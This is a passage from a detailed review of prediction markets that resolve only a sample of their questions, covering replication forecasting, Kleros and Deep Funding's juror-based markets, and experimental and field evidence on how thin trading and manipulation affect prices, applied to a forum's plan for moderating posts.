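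These percentages are consistent with a sample of 29 tested claims. If so, the final prices were wrong on only two more claims than the opening prices. That difference is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but it gives no sign that trading improved them. The lack of improvement would fit with rare tests discouraging people from reading each paper closely, although the claims also concerned a new subject on which few people had much expertise.

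The forum could run the same comparison on its own posts by recording the opening price its software sets. If final prices predicted a hundred verdicts no better than opening prices did, the forum could stop paying for the trading.

### Markets in which every study was tested

Earlier replication markets resolved every claim. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of them, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers answered a survey, then traded for ten days to two weeks through an automated market maker. If a closing price above 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets' predictions were correct 73% of the time, the same figure as in SCORE.

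The markets were too optimistic. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that 28 of their 31 predicted failures were correct, but only 47 of their 72 predicted successes. Overall, traders expected 72 of the 103 findings to replicate, and only 50 did. Prices below 0.50 were therefore much more reliable than prices above it. If the forum's prices had a similar bias, the forum could correct for it after enough verdicts, for example by removing only posts that closed above 0.60.

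| Contest | Claims forecast | Claims tested | Share of forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier projects | 103 | 103 | Market 73%, survey 66% |
| SCORE, main contest | 3,000 | 37 | Replication Markets 73%, repliCATS 68% |
| SCORE, COVID-19 preprints | 100 | About 29 | Opening price 76%, final price 69%, survey 72% |

The two figures of 73% come from numbers too small to show that testing only a sample does no harm. Allowing for chance, accuracy in the main SCORE contest could have been about 17 percentage points higher or lower than in the earlier markets.

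SCORE also drew on a much wider range of papers than the earlier projects, which included 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science* and 24 classic and recent psychology studies. Researchers may already have heard rumours about those studies. But SCORE's markets had the advantage of opening prices based on what the earlier projects had shown about p-values. Trading was also much thinner in SCORE. According to Gordon, the earlier markets made 95% of their improvement in the first 31 hours, after 56 trades, whereas the first SCORE round averaged fewer than six trades per claim. The low chance of a test may explain some of that difference, as may having 300 claims to trade at once.

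A better experiment would give the same traders a set of claims, announce that half were certain to be tested and the other half had a 3% chance, and then test all of them after trading closed. This would show how much less accurate people are when they expect few verdicts, without confusing that effect with differences in the studies or the traders. The organisers would have to either deceive the traders somewhat or decide later to fund the extra tests. The experiment would be expensive with replications but cheaper with forum posts, since judging 100 posts would cost $50,000.

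People can dispute even the result of a completed replication. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of success to SCORE's replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Traders could still be paid without controversy because their contracts had defined success in advance as a statistically significant result in the original direction. The forum needs to be equally specific about its panel, because many verdicts could depend on whether three votes out of five are enough for removal.

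### Testing the studies with the highest and lowest prices

Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* describes a market in which 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 experiments from the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* would replicate. The organisers repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the highest-priced findings, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-priced.

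This shows that the prices were informative, but it overstates how accurate they would have been on an ordinary sample. The organisers mostly tested the claims about which traders were most confident, and left out 15 of the 17 claims with mid-range prices. A forum that checked only posts priced near 0 or 1 would similarly overestimate its market's accuracy, and learn little about the posts its moderators most need help with.

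The selection rule also creates the incentive problem that Chen and colleagues analysed. If the two random studies came from the 17 in the middle, each of those 17 had about a 12% chance of being tested, while the others were certain to be. Under their theorem, winnings and losses on the two random studies would have to be about 8.5 times as large as those on the other tested studies to remove any reward for pushing a price into or out of the extremes.

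In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues also compared the prices with average survey answers across the 41 studies. The correlation was 0.90, so the survey contained most of the information in the prices.

### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

In a much smaller experiment, people forecast the conclusions of a careful judge, which is closer to the forum's goal. Gooen had proposed scaling up a trusted evaluator's work by having others predict her scores, and Gooen, Lagerros and Van Nostrand tried this in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019). Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation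 than continental Europe's.

She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate of how likely it was to be true. Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly through effective altruism events and forecasting websites, then predicted what she would say after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. After they had finished, she drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours investigating them.

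Both she and the forecasters gave their answers as probability distributions. For example, she might say that after ten more hours of research she would probably be between 60% and 80% confident in a claim. The organisers scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where zero is perfect. The forecasters came much closer to her considered view than her own three-minute estimates did. The average of the 19 forecasts scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Her three-minute estimates scored around −4, comparable to giving a 5% chance to an event that happens.

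The result is encouraging, but it comes from eight judgements by one person. Before she began, the organisers gave her the sources and arguments from the forecasters' comments, with the probabilities and opinions removed. She informally estimated that this saved her up to an hour on some claims, but it may also have led her towards the forecasters' conclusions. After reaching her verdicts, she read the full comments and forecasts and did not change any answers.

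To test her consistency, she spent another three hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. The organisers found her highly consistent. This is useful evidence that forecasters were predicting a stable opinion, although rereading one's own notes is an easy test to pass. Another researcher with the same 45 minutes might have reached different conclusions.

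The organisers later repeated the exercise with crowdworkers, who earned about $15 an hour and could win a small bonus. Their forecasts also scored around −4, and their 95% confidence band overlapped the first group's for most of the contest. When the organisers compared only the middle of each distribution, the crowdworkers did worse than the three-minute estimates. Unlike the first group, the crowdworkers did not know who would judge the claims. They also put in less effort and had less experience, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. The obvious precaution for the forum is to tell traders as much as possible about how its panel thinks.

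The forecasts cost 20% more than Van Nostrand's own research, counting the value of everyone's time except the organisers'. If forecasting a question costs r times as much as judging it, then forecasting every question and judging a fraction q of them costs r + q times as much as judging them all. In this experiment r was 1.2 and q was 0.8, so it cost twice as much as having her evaluate all ten claims.

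Forecasting could be made much cheaper, because most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. If two forecasters cost a proportionate share of the total, r, the cost of forecasting a claim relative to judging it, would fall to about 0.13. If the evaluator judged one claim in ten, the whole process would then cost about 23% as much as judging every claim. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the person who forecast first on most questions was also one of the best in the group. Later forecasters could also see the running average and may have stayed close to it.

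The experiment provides little evidence about whether people work hard when few claims are judged, because each claim had an 80% chance of being judged and the organisers paid a base sum as well as a reward for beating the group's average. They suggested that a future contest could ask about 100 claims and judge only ten, but noted that the rewards would have to rise in proportion.

### Predicting other forecasters

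If good forecasters mostly agree, an organiser might be able to pay them for predicting one another and skip the verdicts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to predict other forecasters' forecasts. Their first study used questions whose answers the researchers could check, and randomly assigned some people to this method and others to ordinary forecasting under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

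Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because people who have to match each other without talking look for an obvious meeting point, and if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, that point is the most accurate answer. Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market relies on the same kind of equilibrium. The experiment gives some evidence that people reach this equilibrium, and because participants were randomly assigned, differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result.

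It is harder to say whether the method would work for the forum. People answering a factual question probably look at the same evidence whether they are trying to be accurate or to match each other, but with a forum post, trying to match others may mean predicting their hasty first impressions instead of the panel's verdict.

The forum could test this on its 20 judged posts. It would ask one group to predict the panel's verdicts and another to predict the forecasts of a third group, then compare both sets of predictions with the actual verdicts. Posts on which the panel changed its mind during the hearing would be the most informative.

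### Markets or scored polls

In a *prediction poll*, people submit probabilities and the organisers score them, as in the forum's forecasting contest. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Atanasov and colleagues, describes the first large experiment to compare prediction polls with markets. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts.

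Polls did better when the researchers combined the answers more carefully. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Atanasov says that the most accurate predictions came from polls of forecasters working in teams, with their answers combined by statistical algorithms. He notes that markets also give skilled people more influence, because they earn more and can then place larger bets.

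Skilled traders build up wealth slowly when the organisers resolve few questions. A poll also has few verdicts, but its organisers can use other clues to decide whose answers to trust. The Replication Markets team planned one score that gave more weight to people whose answers varied more from claim to claim, since such people tend to forecast better. Someone who reports 0.50 on everything would have no influence. The organisers can change these weights later, whereas a market's closing prices already reflect how much money each trader had.

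In the four earlier replication projects, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%, but Liu and colleagues say that those surveys offered no reward for accuracy. The same people also answered the survey first, so by the time they traded they had had longer to think and could learn from the prices. In the COVID-19 project, the surveys did offer rewards and were slightly more accurate than the final market prices. Given these results, and the cost of subsidising a market on every question, a paid poll seems the better choice for the forum.

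Choosing the right forecasters may matter more than choosing between markets and team polls. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using both large crowds and small groups of elite forecasters, and found that the small groups were more accurate. The data came from a four-year tournament with about 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, according to *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on Overcoming Bias.

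Identifying elite forecasters requires a track record for each forecaster, which would take several weeks of verdicts to build. The forum could speed this up by keeping some old verdicts private and asking every applicant to predict them. It would pay for those hearings once and could reuse the verdicts until they leaked.

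## Markets in use: film ratings and software funding

Two real-money systems are much closer to the forum's scheme than the replication contests are. In one, traders predict how much one man will enjoy the films on a list. In the other, they predict how experts would value pieces of free software, and the prices determine each project's share of $350,000. Both systems came out of the Ethereum blockchain community and draw on Buterin's idea of distilled human judgement.

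### One man's taste in films

Kleros runs an online court in which randomly selected jurors settle disputes. In a 2025 conference talk, *Prediction markets for distilled human judgement*, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, presented the idea of betting on his own taste in films. He asked people on social media to suggest films he would like or dislike and pointed them to a public record of his past ratings. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes the resulting system, Foresight, which has a market on each of 16 films.

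Traders in each market bet on the percentile score Lesaege would give a film if he watched it. A score of 65 means he liked the film more than 65% of those he has rated. An UP token pays one cent per point of the score, and a DOWN token pays the rest of the dollar. If the market's estimate is 60, an UP token costs about 60 cents. A trader who buys one gains 15 cents if Lesaege scores the film at 75 and loses 20 cents if he scores it at 40. The price should therefore settle near the average score that traders expect.

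Lesaege watches only five of the films: the three with the highest market estimates, one picked at random, and one he chooses himself. Tokens for the other 11 redeem at what Kleros calls a neutral value, so nobody gains or loses on them.

Foresight splits each deposit into tokens for all 16 films. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a similar split for software markets, and it solves much of the problem of tied-up money. For the films, a $100 deposit would buy 100 tokens for every film, each worth 20 cents if Lesaege watches that film and nothing otherwise. He watches five, so the full set always pays back $100. To bet on one film, a trader swaps that film's tokens for UP or DOWN tokens. If Lesaege doesn't watch it, her tokens for the five films he does watch still return her whole deposit. The same $100 also lets her bet $20 on every other film. On the forum, with 20 verdicts,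 a $20 deposit would cover a $1 bet on each of 1,000 posts.

Someone still has to report Lesaege's scores. Anyone can submit an answer by posting a bond, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it by doubling the bond. Anyone can also ask Kleros's court for a final ruling at any point. The jurors then decide what score he gave, which is much easier than deciding what score the film deserved.

The choice of films creates the selection problems described earlier. Anyone can see which three prices are highest, so a trader who is losing on the third film can push it out of the top three to get her money back, although Kleros writes that nobody knows in advance which five films Lesaege will watch. Lesaege's own pick also depends on knowledge that traders lack, and payoffs cannot be scaled to correct for this because nobody knows how likely he is to pick a given film.

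Kleros calls the experiment a low-stakes beta test and does not appear to have published Lesaege's scores or the traders' results. Even if published, five scores would be weak evidence of the market's accuracy, especially as only one is for a randomly chosen film. A good comparison for the market's predictions would be a program that predicts his scores from his past ratings.

Kleros plans to use the same software for property. Traders would predict the value a professional appraiser would give each property in a pool, and appraisers would visit only some of the properties. Kleros expects significant savings if this works, but no results seem to have come out yet. The experiment would be a harder test than the films, because an owner who wants to borrow against a house gains from a high price.

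### From comparisons to money

Deep Funding tries to divide money among the open-source projects that Ethereum relies on. These projects cost nothing to use and they build on one another, so a donor can learn little from ordinary prices about what each is worth. The project's slogan comes from Buterin's February 2025 essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". In Kleros's summary of the essay, people make a few high-quality judgements, and AI systems and traders compete to extend them to everything else.

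*Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, a post by an organiser at the Ethereum Foundation, explains the idea with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. Many AI models grade all 1,000, and the model whose grades are closest to hers on those 100 sets the grades for the other 900. The post also presents this as a way to keep AI aligned, since only models that predict their operators' decisions gain influence.

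The first pilot covered about 4,300 repositories (a repository holds a project's code). Buterin committed more than $170,000 for the projects, and model builders competed for another $30,000. Jurors saw two projects at a time and said which was more important and by what factor.

These answers rarely fit together. Suppose one juror rates project A twice as valuable as B, another rates B three times as valuable as C, and a third rates A ten times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth six times as much as C. The organisers give each project i a score s_i and choose the scores so that each difference s_i − s_j is as close as possible to the logarithm of the ratio a juror gave. The project's weight is then

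w_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_k) over all projects k)

If the organisers minimise squared errors in this example, A gets 65% of the weight, B 27% and C 8%. Their market instead uses a formula called Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squaring does and so reduces the effect of a single extreme answer.

Early contests gave prizes to the models that best matched the jurors' judgments. Yeung and colleagues wanted a market instead, partly because a contest tempts people to enter several models and hope that one does well. Traders can also specialise in the projects they understand, whereas contestants had to submit a weight for every project.

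*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status update from the organisers, explains how market prices determine grants in the 24th funding round of Gitcoin, a platform that runs such rounds for open-source software. One market sets each project's weight, which is its share of the $350,000. In the update's example, a weight of 0.1 brings a project $35,000. A second market predicts the project's originality score, the share of the credit that belongs to the project itself instead of to its dependencies, the software it uses. If the score is 80%, the project keeps $28,000, and a third market divides the other $7,000 among its dependencies.

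In the design by Yeung and colleagues, the originality and dependency markets follow the forum's scheme most closely, because traders win or lose money only on the projects that jurors evaluate. The paper compares traders to students who must study every topic because any of them might be on the exam. The argument for trusting the prices of unevaluated projects depends on choosing projects at random, but the paper also suggests evaluating projects when their prices are volatile or when someone pays for it. A project's team would be more likely to pay if it expected a score above the current price, and traders would then have to forecast the scores of projects whose teams thought the market undervalued them.

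### How far the jurors agree

*Deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), by a volunteer who helped design the voting process, examines 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. The volunteer measured agreement on the pairs that exactly two jurors judged.

| | Core projects | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Pairs judged by exactly two jurors | 60 | 28 |
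| Agreement on the better project | 63% | 89% |
| Best possible accuracy in predicting one juror | 75% | 94% |

The last row follows from the one above it. If a fraction a of jurors prefers the more popular project in a pair, two random jurors agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 63% when a is about 0.75. So a forecaster who always knew which core project most jurors preferred would correctly predict a single juror's choice at most about 75% of the time. With only 60 pairs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 51% to 74%, and the low end is barely above the 50% expected if jurors chose at random.

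Agreement was probably higher on dependencies because the questions were easier. The dependencies range from critical libraries to minor utilities, while all the core projects matter to Ethereum.

The volunteer found little sign that longer thinking led to better decisions, and suggested asking jurors to make more decisions, faster. The evidence for this advice is weak, because the volunteer estimated thinking time from the gap between votes, which includes typing, and jurors may have spent longer on difficult pairs. The volunteer also had no independent measure of which answers were right. A better test would randomly assign jurors to spend one minute or an hour on the same pair and compare how well each group agreed with a careful panel.

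These jurors spent only minutes on each question, so using a market to predict their answers saves little effort unless there are thousands of questions or experts are hard to recruit.

### What the organisers learned

Both difficulties arose in practice. Allan Niemerg, who built a new voting application for the round, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the earlier trial took about nine months to collect roughly 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. The jurors disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time, a similar rate to that in the volunteer's analysis, which probably covers some of the same votes.

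Jurors also exaggerated. In their median answer, one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers reconciled all the answers, Solidity's share came to roughly 25% of all funding, a consequence the juror had no way to see.

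David Gasquez, one of the contestants, says in his notes, also titled *Deep Funding*, that the choice of formula greatly affects the weights. In the pilot, the repository of proposals for improving Ethereum received 30%, which jurors thought unreasonable. None of them had been asked whether it deserved that much. A trader in such a market has to predict the formula's output as well as the jurors' opinions, and no juror may endorse the result.

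Niemerg's application gave jurors an AI-written summary of each project, the feature they liked most. It also showed them which project an AI model would choose, by what multiple, and why. Niemerg built the model from weights Gasquez had produced and instructed it to depart from them in fewer than 10% of cases. He meant the suggestions as a reference point that jurors could reject. But a juror who follows them rewards traders for copying the model, regardless of the project's worth.

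This problem is worse for dependencies. Niemerg used AI to estimate their weights, and the organisers used these estimates both to open the market and to pre-fill the form sent to maintainers (the people who look after a project). A maintainer might correct four to seven entries in a list of 70. For the rest, the human verdict is the AI's estimate, so a trader who corrects a mistake that the maintainer overlooks will lose money. Niemerg writes that the AI model and the voting tool "ended up reinforcing each other", which he considers useful. This reinforcement would also make the market look more accurate than it was.

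Niemerg concludes that motivation is a bigger obstacle than software. After a public launch that Buterin shared on social media, about 50 people logged in and roughly 20 completed the whole process. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally, and the best came from sessions in which an organiser sat with a maintainer. Jurors' only reward was recognition. Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive money. This would produce more judgements from people who know the software, but they would be judging their competitors. Paying independent experts would avoid that conflict.

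### The $350,000 round

The round covers 98 repositories. The organisers carried over 44 from the trial and used the trial's winning model to select 80 of 201 new candidates. They kept the 53 that met the eligibility rules and added the repository for Deep Funding itself. The winning model also set the market's opening prices.

At the time of the organisers' update, about 50 people had made roughly 500 judgements: 200 comparisons between the main repositories, 240 between dependencies, and 50 assessments of originality. Traders had bet only $1,500. The two leading repositories had weights of 3.3% and 3.1%, or about $11,600 and $10,900 before any payment to their dependencies.

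The organisers argue that manipulation helps the market, because a project that inflates its own price gives other traders a chance to profit. In their example, a project buys UP tokens until its originality price reaches 100%, but jurors later set the score at 80%. The project loses up to 20 cents on each token, and people who bought DOWN tokens for less than 20 cents make money. However, the risk of losing money this way deters manipulation only if enough traders are watching, and a repository with a 3.3% weight would gain $2,310 in funding from that change in price, more than everyone had bet in the round.

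As a further safeguard, Gitcoin lets jurors or operators override prices with their own judgements when they suspect manipulation or see high volatility. This protects the money but means the market doesn't fully determine the grants. A committee of three, including one of the round's operators, also decides which of the jurors' judgements are explained well enough to count towards the result. Traders therefore have to predict both the jurors' opinions and which opinions the committee will accept. The organisers acknowledge that the committee has significant power and have asked for advice on its design.

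Some traders also have less reason to bet honestly because they are betting with someone else's money. Seer, the company that runs the markets, lends them credits, lets them keep any profit, and asks them to return only what is left if they lose. Suppose a trader with a $100 credit thinks a yes share is worth its price of 70 cents. With her own money, she would expect to gain nothing by buying. With the credit, she has a 70% chance of a $42.86 profit and loses nothing otherwise, so she expects to gain $30. She would still want to buy if the share were somewhat overpriced. Seer reserves the credits for people who perform well, which may discourage reckless bets by traders who hope to receive more.

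### What anyone has measured

In the trial, ten model builders received subsidies to trade. The organisers report that five made a profit and three a small loss, and call this good news for the mechanism. These results are weak evidence of accuracy, because the market maker's subsidy means most traders can profit.

The market maker's losses are more informative. The organisers supplied about $44,000 and got back about $38,000. A market maker pays traders for improving its prices, so if traders took most of the $6,000 difference, the final prices were probably better overall than the opening ones. But the organisers had made 407 of the trial's 628 public comparisons available for training or testing models, so traders may have earned some of their profit from answers that were already public. The organisers also only assume that the market improved on its opening prices.

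The organisers also had trouble choosing the market's depth, and found that the amount of money in the market maker influenced the weights too much.

The published scores for individual models are equally hard to interpret. The contest adds up the absolute differences between a model's weights and the jurors'. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* reports a total error of 0.477 when predicting each repository from the others. Half of that figure is the share of money that would go to the wrong projects by the jurors' standards, about $83,000 of the $350,000. The entrant does not report the error for equal shares. Another entry in the same thread had an error of almost zero on the public leaderboard, apparently because it reproduced jury weights that were already public. Changing the weights of projects that no juror had evaluated did not affect its score. The organisers are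 withholding some jury judgements for the final ranking, which should be a better test.

*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes an earlier contest with a clearer result, in which eleven models predicted how Gitcoin's previous round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. But every prediction could eventually be checked against the actual grants, so the contest did not test whether models do well when judges evaluate only a sample.

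The entrant with the error of 0.477 expected projects on which many others depend to receive high weights, but found a slight negative correlation of −0.13. Jurors preferred the programs that run the Ethereum network and the documents that specify it. The entrant called dependency the "wrong signal" and stopped using it to measure importance. Because Deep Funding rewards entrants for predicting the jury, this was sensible whether or not the jury was right to give widely used libraries only moderate weights.

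Yeung and colleagues hope that a market can correct such biases. They argue that traders who don't know how jurors are biased will price each project at its true value, and they suggest hiding jurors' identities during trading. But model builders can learn any biases the jurors share from the hundreds of earlier comparisons that the organisers have published for them. Hiding jurors' identities could also make forecasts worse, as it may have done for the crowdworkers who tried to predict Van Nostrand's conclusions.

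Gasquez asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay the main projects according to the jurors' comparisons. These comparisons are supposed to connect all 98 repositories, so they already give each one a weight. The best reason for a market is that these weights are noisy. With 200 comparisons, each repository appears in only about four, and traders might add knowledge that the jurors lack. The organisers could test this by setting aside 50 comparisons and checking whether the closing prices predict them better than the opening prices do, or better than weights fitted to the other 150. A market would be more useful for the thousands of dependencies, which jurors could never compare in full, provided that maintainers judged a random sample without first seeing the AI's estimates.

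The organisers planned to publish the jurors' evaluations, pay the traders and set the grants when Gitcoin's 25th round ended. They do not appear to have published a final result. Buterin has since said that Deep Funding takes the right basic approach but needs structural changes, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik backs Gitcoin deep funding after GG23 challenge win*.

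## Experiments and field data on thin trading and manipulation

Because the panel judges so few posts, a false price will usually stay false unless another trader notices it and finds it worth correcting.

### The manipulator as a subsidy

One reason for optimism is that manipulators lose money. Hanson wrote in 1990 that anyone who thinks the odds are wrong can expect to profit by correcting them. A trader who deliberately sets a wrong price therefore offers a profit to everyone who knows better.

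*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalizes this by adding a manipulator, who cares about the price as well as about money, to a standard model of trading. In models of this kind, dealers set the price by watching the flow of orders for signs of inside information. If they expect the manipulator to push the price down on average, they allow for it, and the average push has no effect. The part of the manipulation they fail to predict makes orders harder to interpret, so an informed trader can buy more before the price moves against her. Information then becomes more profitable, more people acquire it, and the price can be more accurate on average than without the manipulator.

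The forum would get less of this benefit from its automated market maker, because L fixes how far each order moves the price. Suppose an author pushes the price of his post from 0.50 to 0.30 with L at $100. A trader who hasn't read the thread but realises the author had no evidence expects to make $8.72 by pushing the price back to 0.50, if a verdict is certain. Reading the thread first, which would leave her 70% sure one way or the other, would add $8.23. It would have added the same amount if nobody had moved the price, so the author's trade pays her to undo it but gives her no extra reason to read. At a resolution rate of 2%, the expected profit from undoing the trade falls to 17 cents.

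Hanson's argument also depends on traders having enough money to move the price back, which is harder if the forum has raised L to make up for rare verdicts. Someone must also be watching post 613 and be able to tell a groundless trade from an informed one.

### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the effect of manipulators in an experiment published in 2006. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to identify the payout. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Their attempts to push prices up were ineffective because the other traders expected this and allowed for it.

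Oprea and colleagues made the task harder in 2007 by hiding the direction in which manipulators wanted to push the price. They gave manipulators a target price unrelated to the truth and a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed that target after watching the market. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than before.

In both experiments, manipulators paid for bad trades out of their own earnings. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by basing the manipulator's pay only on how much a group of forecasters, who could watch the market but not trade, invested in the wrong outcome. The eight ordinary traders each had 300 units of laboratory money and a clue, right two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 100 or nothing. The manipulator knew the true value and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market.

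In two sessions without manipulators, the average price had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best estimate possible from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters did no better than chance, and the investments of those new to the experiment had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth. Manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, while ordinary traders lost an average of 9%, so ordinary traders subsidised manipulators, the opposite of what Hanson's argument predicts.

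Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour manipulators, and ran only one session of each type. They recruited the manipulators from people who had traded in an earlier session, while all the other traders were new. Still, a scammer on the forum would be in a similar position. He makes his money from readers rather than trading, gets his stakes back 98% of the time, and could easily supply a third of the money on a post that few people are watching. He is worse off in one respect, because he does not know what the panel will decide.

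The forecasters who earned the most looked at unfilled offers to buy and sell as well as prices. The surplus of buying offers over selling offers still carried information about the asset's value. The forum's moderators would have no unfilled offers to examine, because an automated market maker fills every order immediately, but they could look for unusual activity. In the experiment, periods with a manipulator averaged 26 trades, compared with 16 in other periods, and average prices were closer to 50. A busy forum market that closes near 0.50 would therefore deserve suspicion, though sending only such posts to the panel would bring back the problems of selecting by price.

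In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied how far managers in an experiment relied on market prices. The managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present, and merely suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. The forum could publish each week's closing prices beside the 20 verdicts to give its moderators some evidence of how much to trust the prices.

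### Attacks on election markets

Attempts to manipulate election odds have mostly had only brief effects. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined trades on the online exchange TradeSports during the 2004 US presidential campaign. On 15 October, a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within about three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A 13-point fall in September took about 45 minutes to reverse.

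The October attacker would have lost more than 10% of the investment by buying the contracts back immediately. But a manipulator who wants headlines may need a false price for only a few minutes. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack cost only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, whereas a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

They also studied the open betting on elections around Wall Street from 1880 to 1944. In 1916, people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars on the presidential race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives backed their own candidates, and opponents accused Tammany Hall, New York's Democratic machine, of using bets as propaganda. Prices moved after these apparent attempts at manipulation but returned to near their previous level within days. In *Historical presidential betting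 markets* (2004), the same economists had judged the market fairly efficient despite such attempts.

In 2000, Rhode and Strumpf made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, amounting to about 2% of all trading. Prices usually returned to their starting level within a few hours.

All of these markets had many traders, who knew that an election would soon settle their bets, but corrections still took minutes to days. The forum uses the last price on Sunday night, so an author who trades a minute before the close needs his false price to last only a minute. The forum could instead close each market at a random moment over the weekend or use the average price over the last few days, although an average would also give less weight to honest traders who find something late.

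Manipulative trades are also hard to identify, because a partisan who overrates his candidate makes much the same trades as someone trying to move the price. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined two years of transactions on the 2012 presidential race at Intrade, another exchange, and found a diverse set of trading strategies.

### Small pushes on 817 markets

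Historical records also can't show where the price would have gone without the attack. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) addressed this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* with a randomised experiment on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought enough yes shares to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, bought enough no shares to lower it by five in another, and left the third alone. The markets had an average of 27 traders each. Moving a price never cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, an amount users could convert into a $2 donation to charity.

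The pushes opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the yes and no groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders undid a quarter of the manipulation in the first week but less than half of it in two months.

Busier markets recovered faster.

| Feature of the market | Share of the push undone in a week, with the feature | Without it |
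|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question listed on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the first of these differences is significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi caution that they did not assign the features at random. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56, traders undid only 37% of the push in a week.

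One likely reason is that traders had little to gain from pushing prices back. If a price started at a correct 50% and someone spent $2 pushing it to 55%, a trader who pushed it back would expect to make about 10 cents. Another is that traders learn from prices. In simulations, Rasooly and Rozzi gave 11 traders limited money and a wide range of fixed opinions, and the traders undid about 40% of a five-point push. When the traders instead adopted the market price as their own opinion, they undid none of it.

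This may also explain why the effect of the attack on Bush's contract disappeared in minutes, while the effects of much smaller pushes on Manifold lasted for months. A drop from 54 to 10 with no news looks like an obvious mispricing to other traders, but a rise from 50 to 55 looks like a trade by someone who knows a little more. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very large shocks may be less persuasive, but they did not vary the size of their pushes enough to test this.

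They repeated the experiment with money between December 2024 and February 2025, on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. This time they moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. As before, prices moved part of the way back, and the effect of the trades was visible throughout the week. Among markets with recent trading, traders reversed 43% of the change in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money markets, so there is no clear sign that real money helped reverse the change.

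Manifold's traders could expect nearly every question to be resolved eventually. On the forum, with L at $100, a trader who undid a push from 50 to 55 would earn an average of 50 cents if the panel were certain to judge the post, but one cent if the panel judged only 2% of posts. Pushes would therefore probably last even longer on the forum than on Manifold.

A single five-point push would change the moderators' decision only on posts priced close to 0.50. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade in each market, and they think a manipulator who traded repeatedly could do more damage. Suppose an author's post stands at 0.60, and he pushes it down by five points on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. If three quarters of each push lasts, the post closes at about 0.49, so it stays up. He has tied up about $28, which he will almost certainly get back.

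### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

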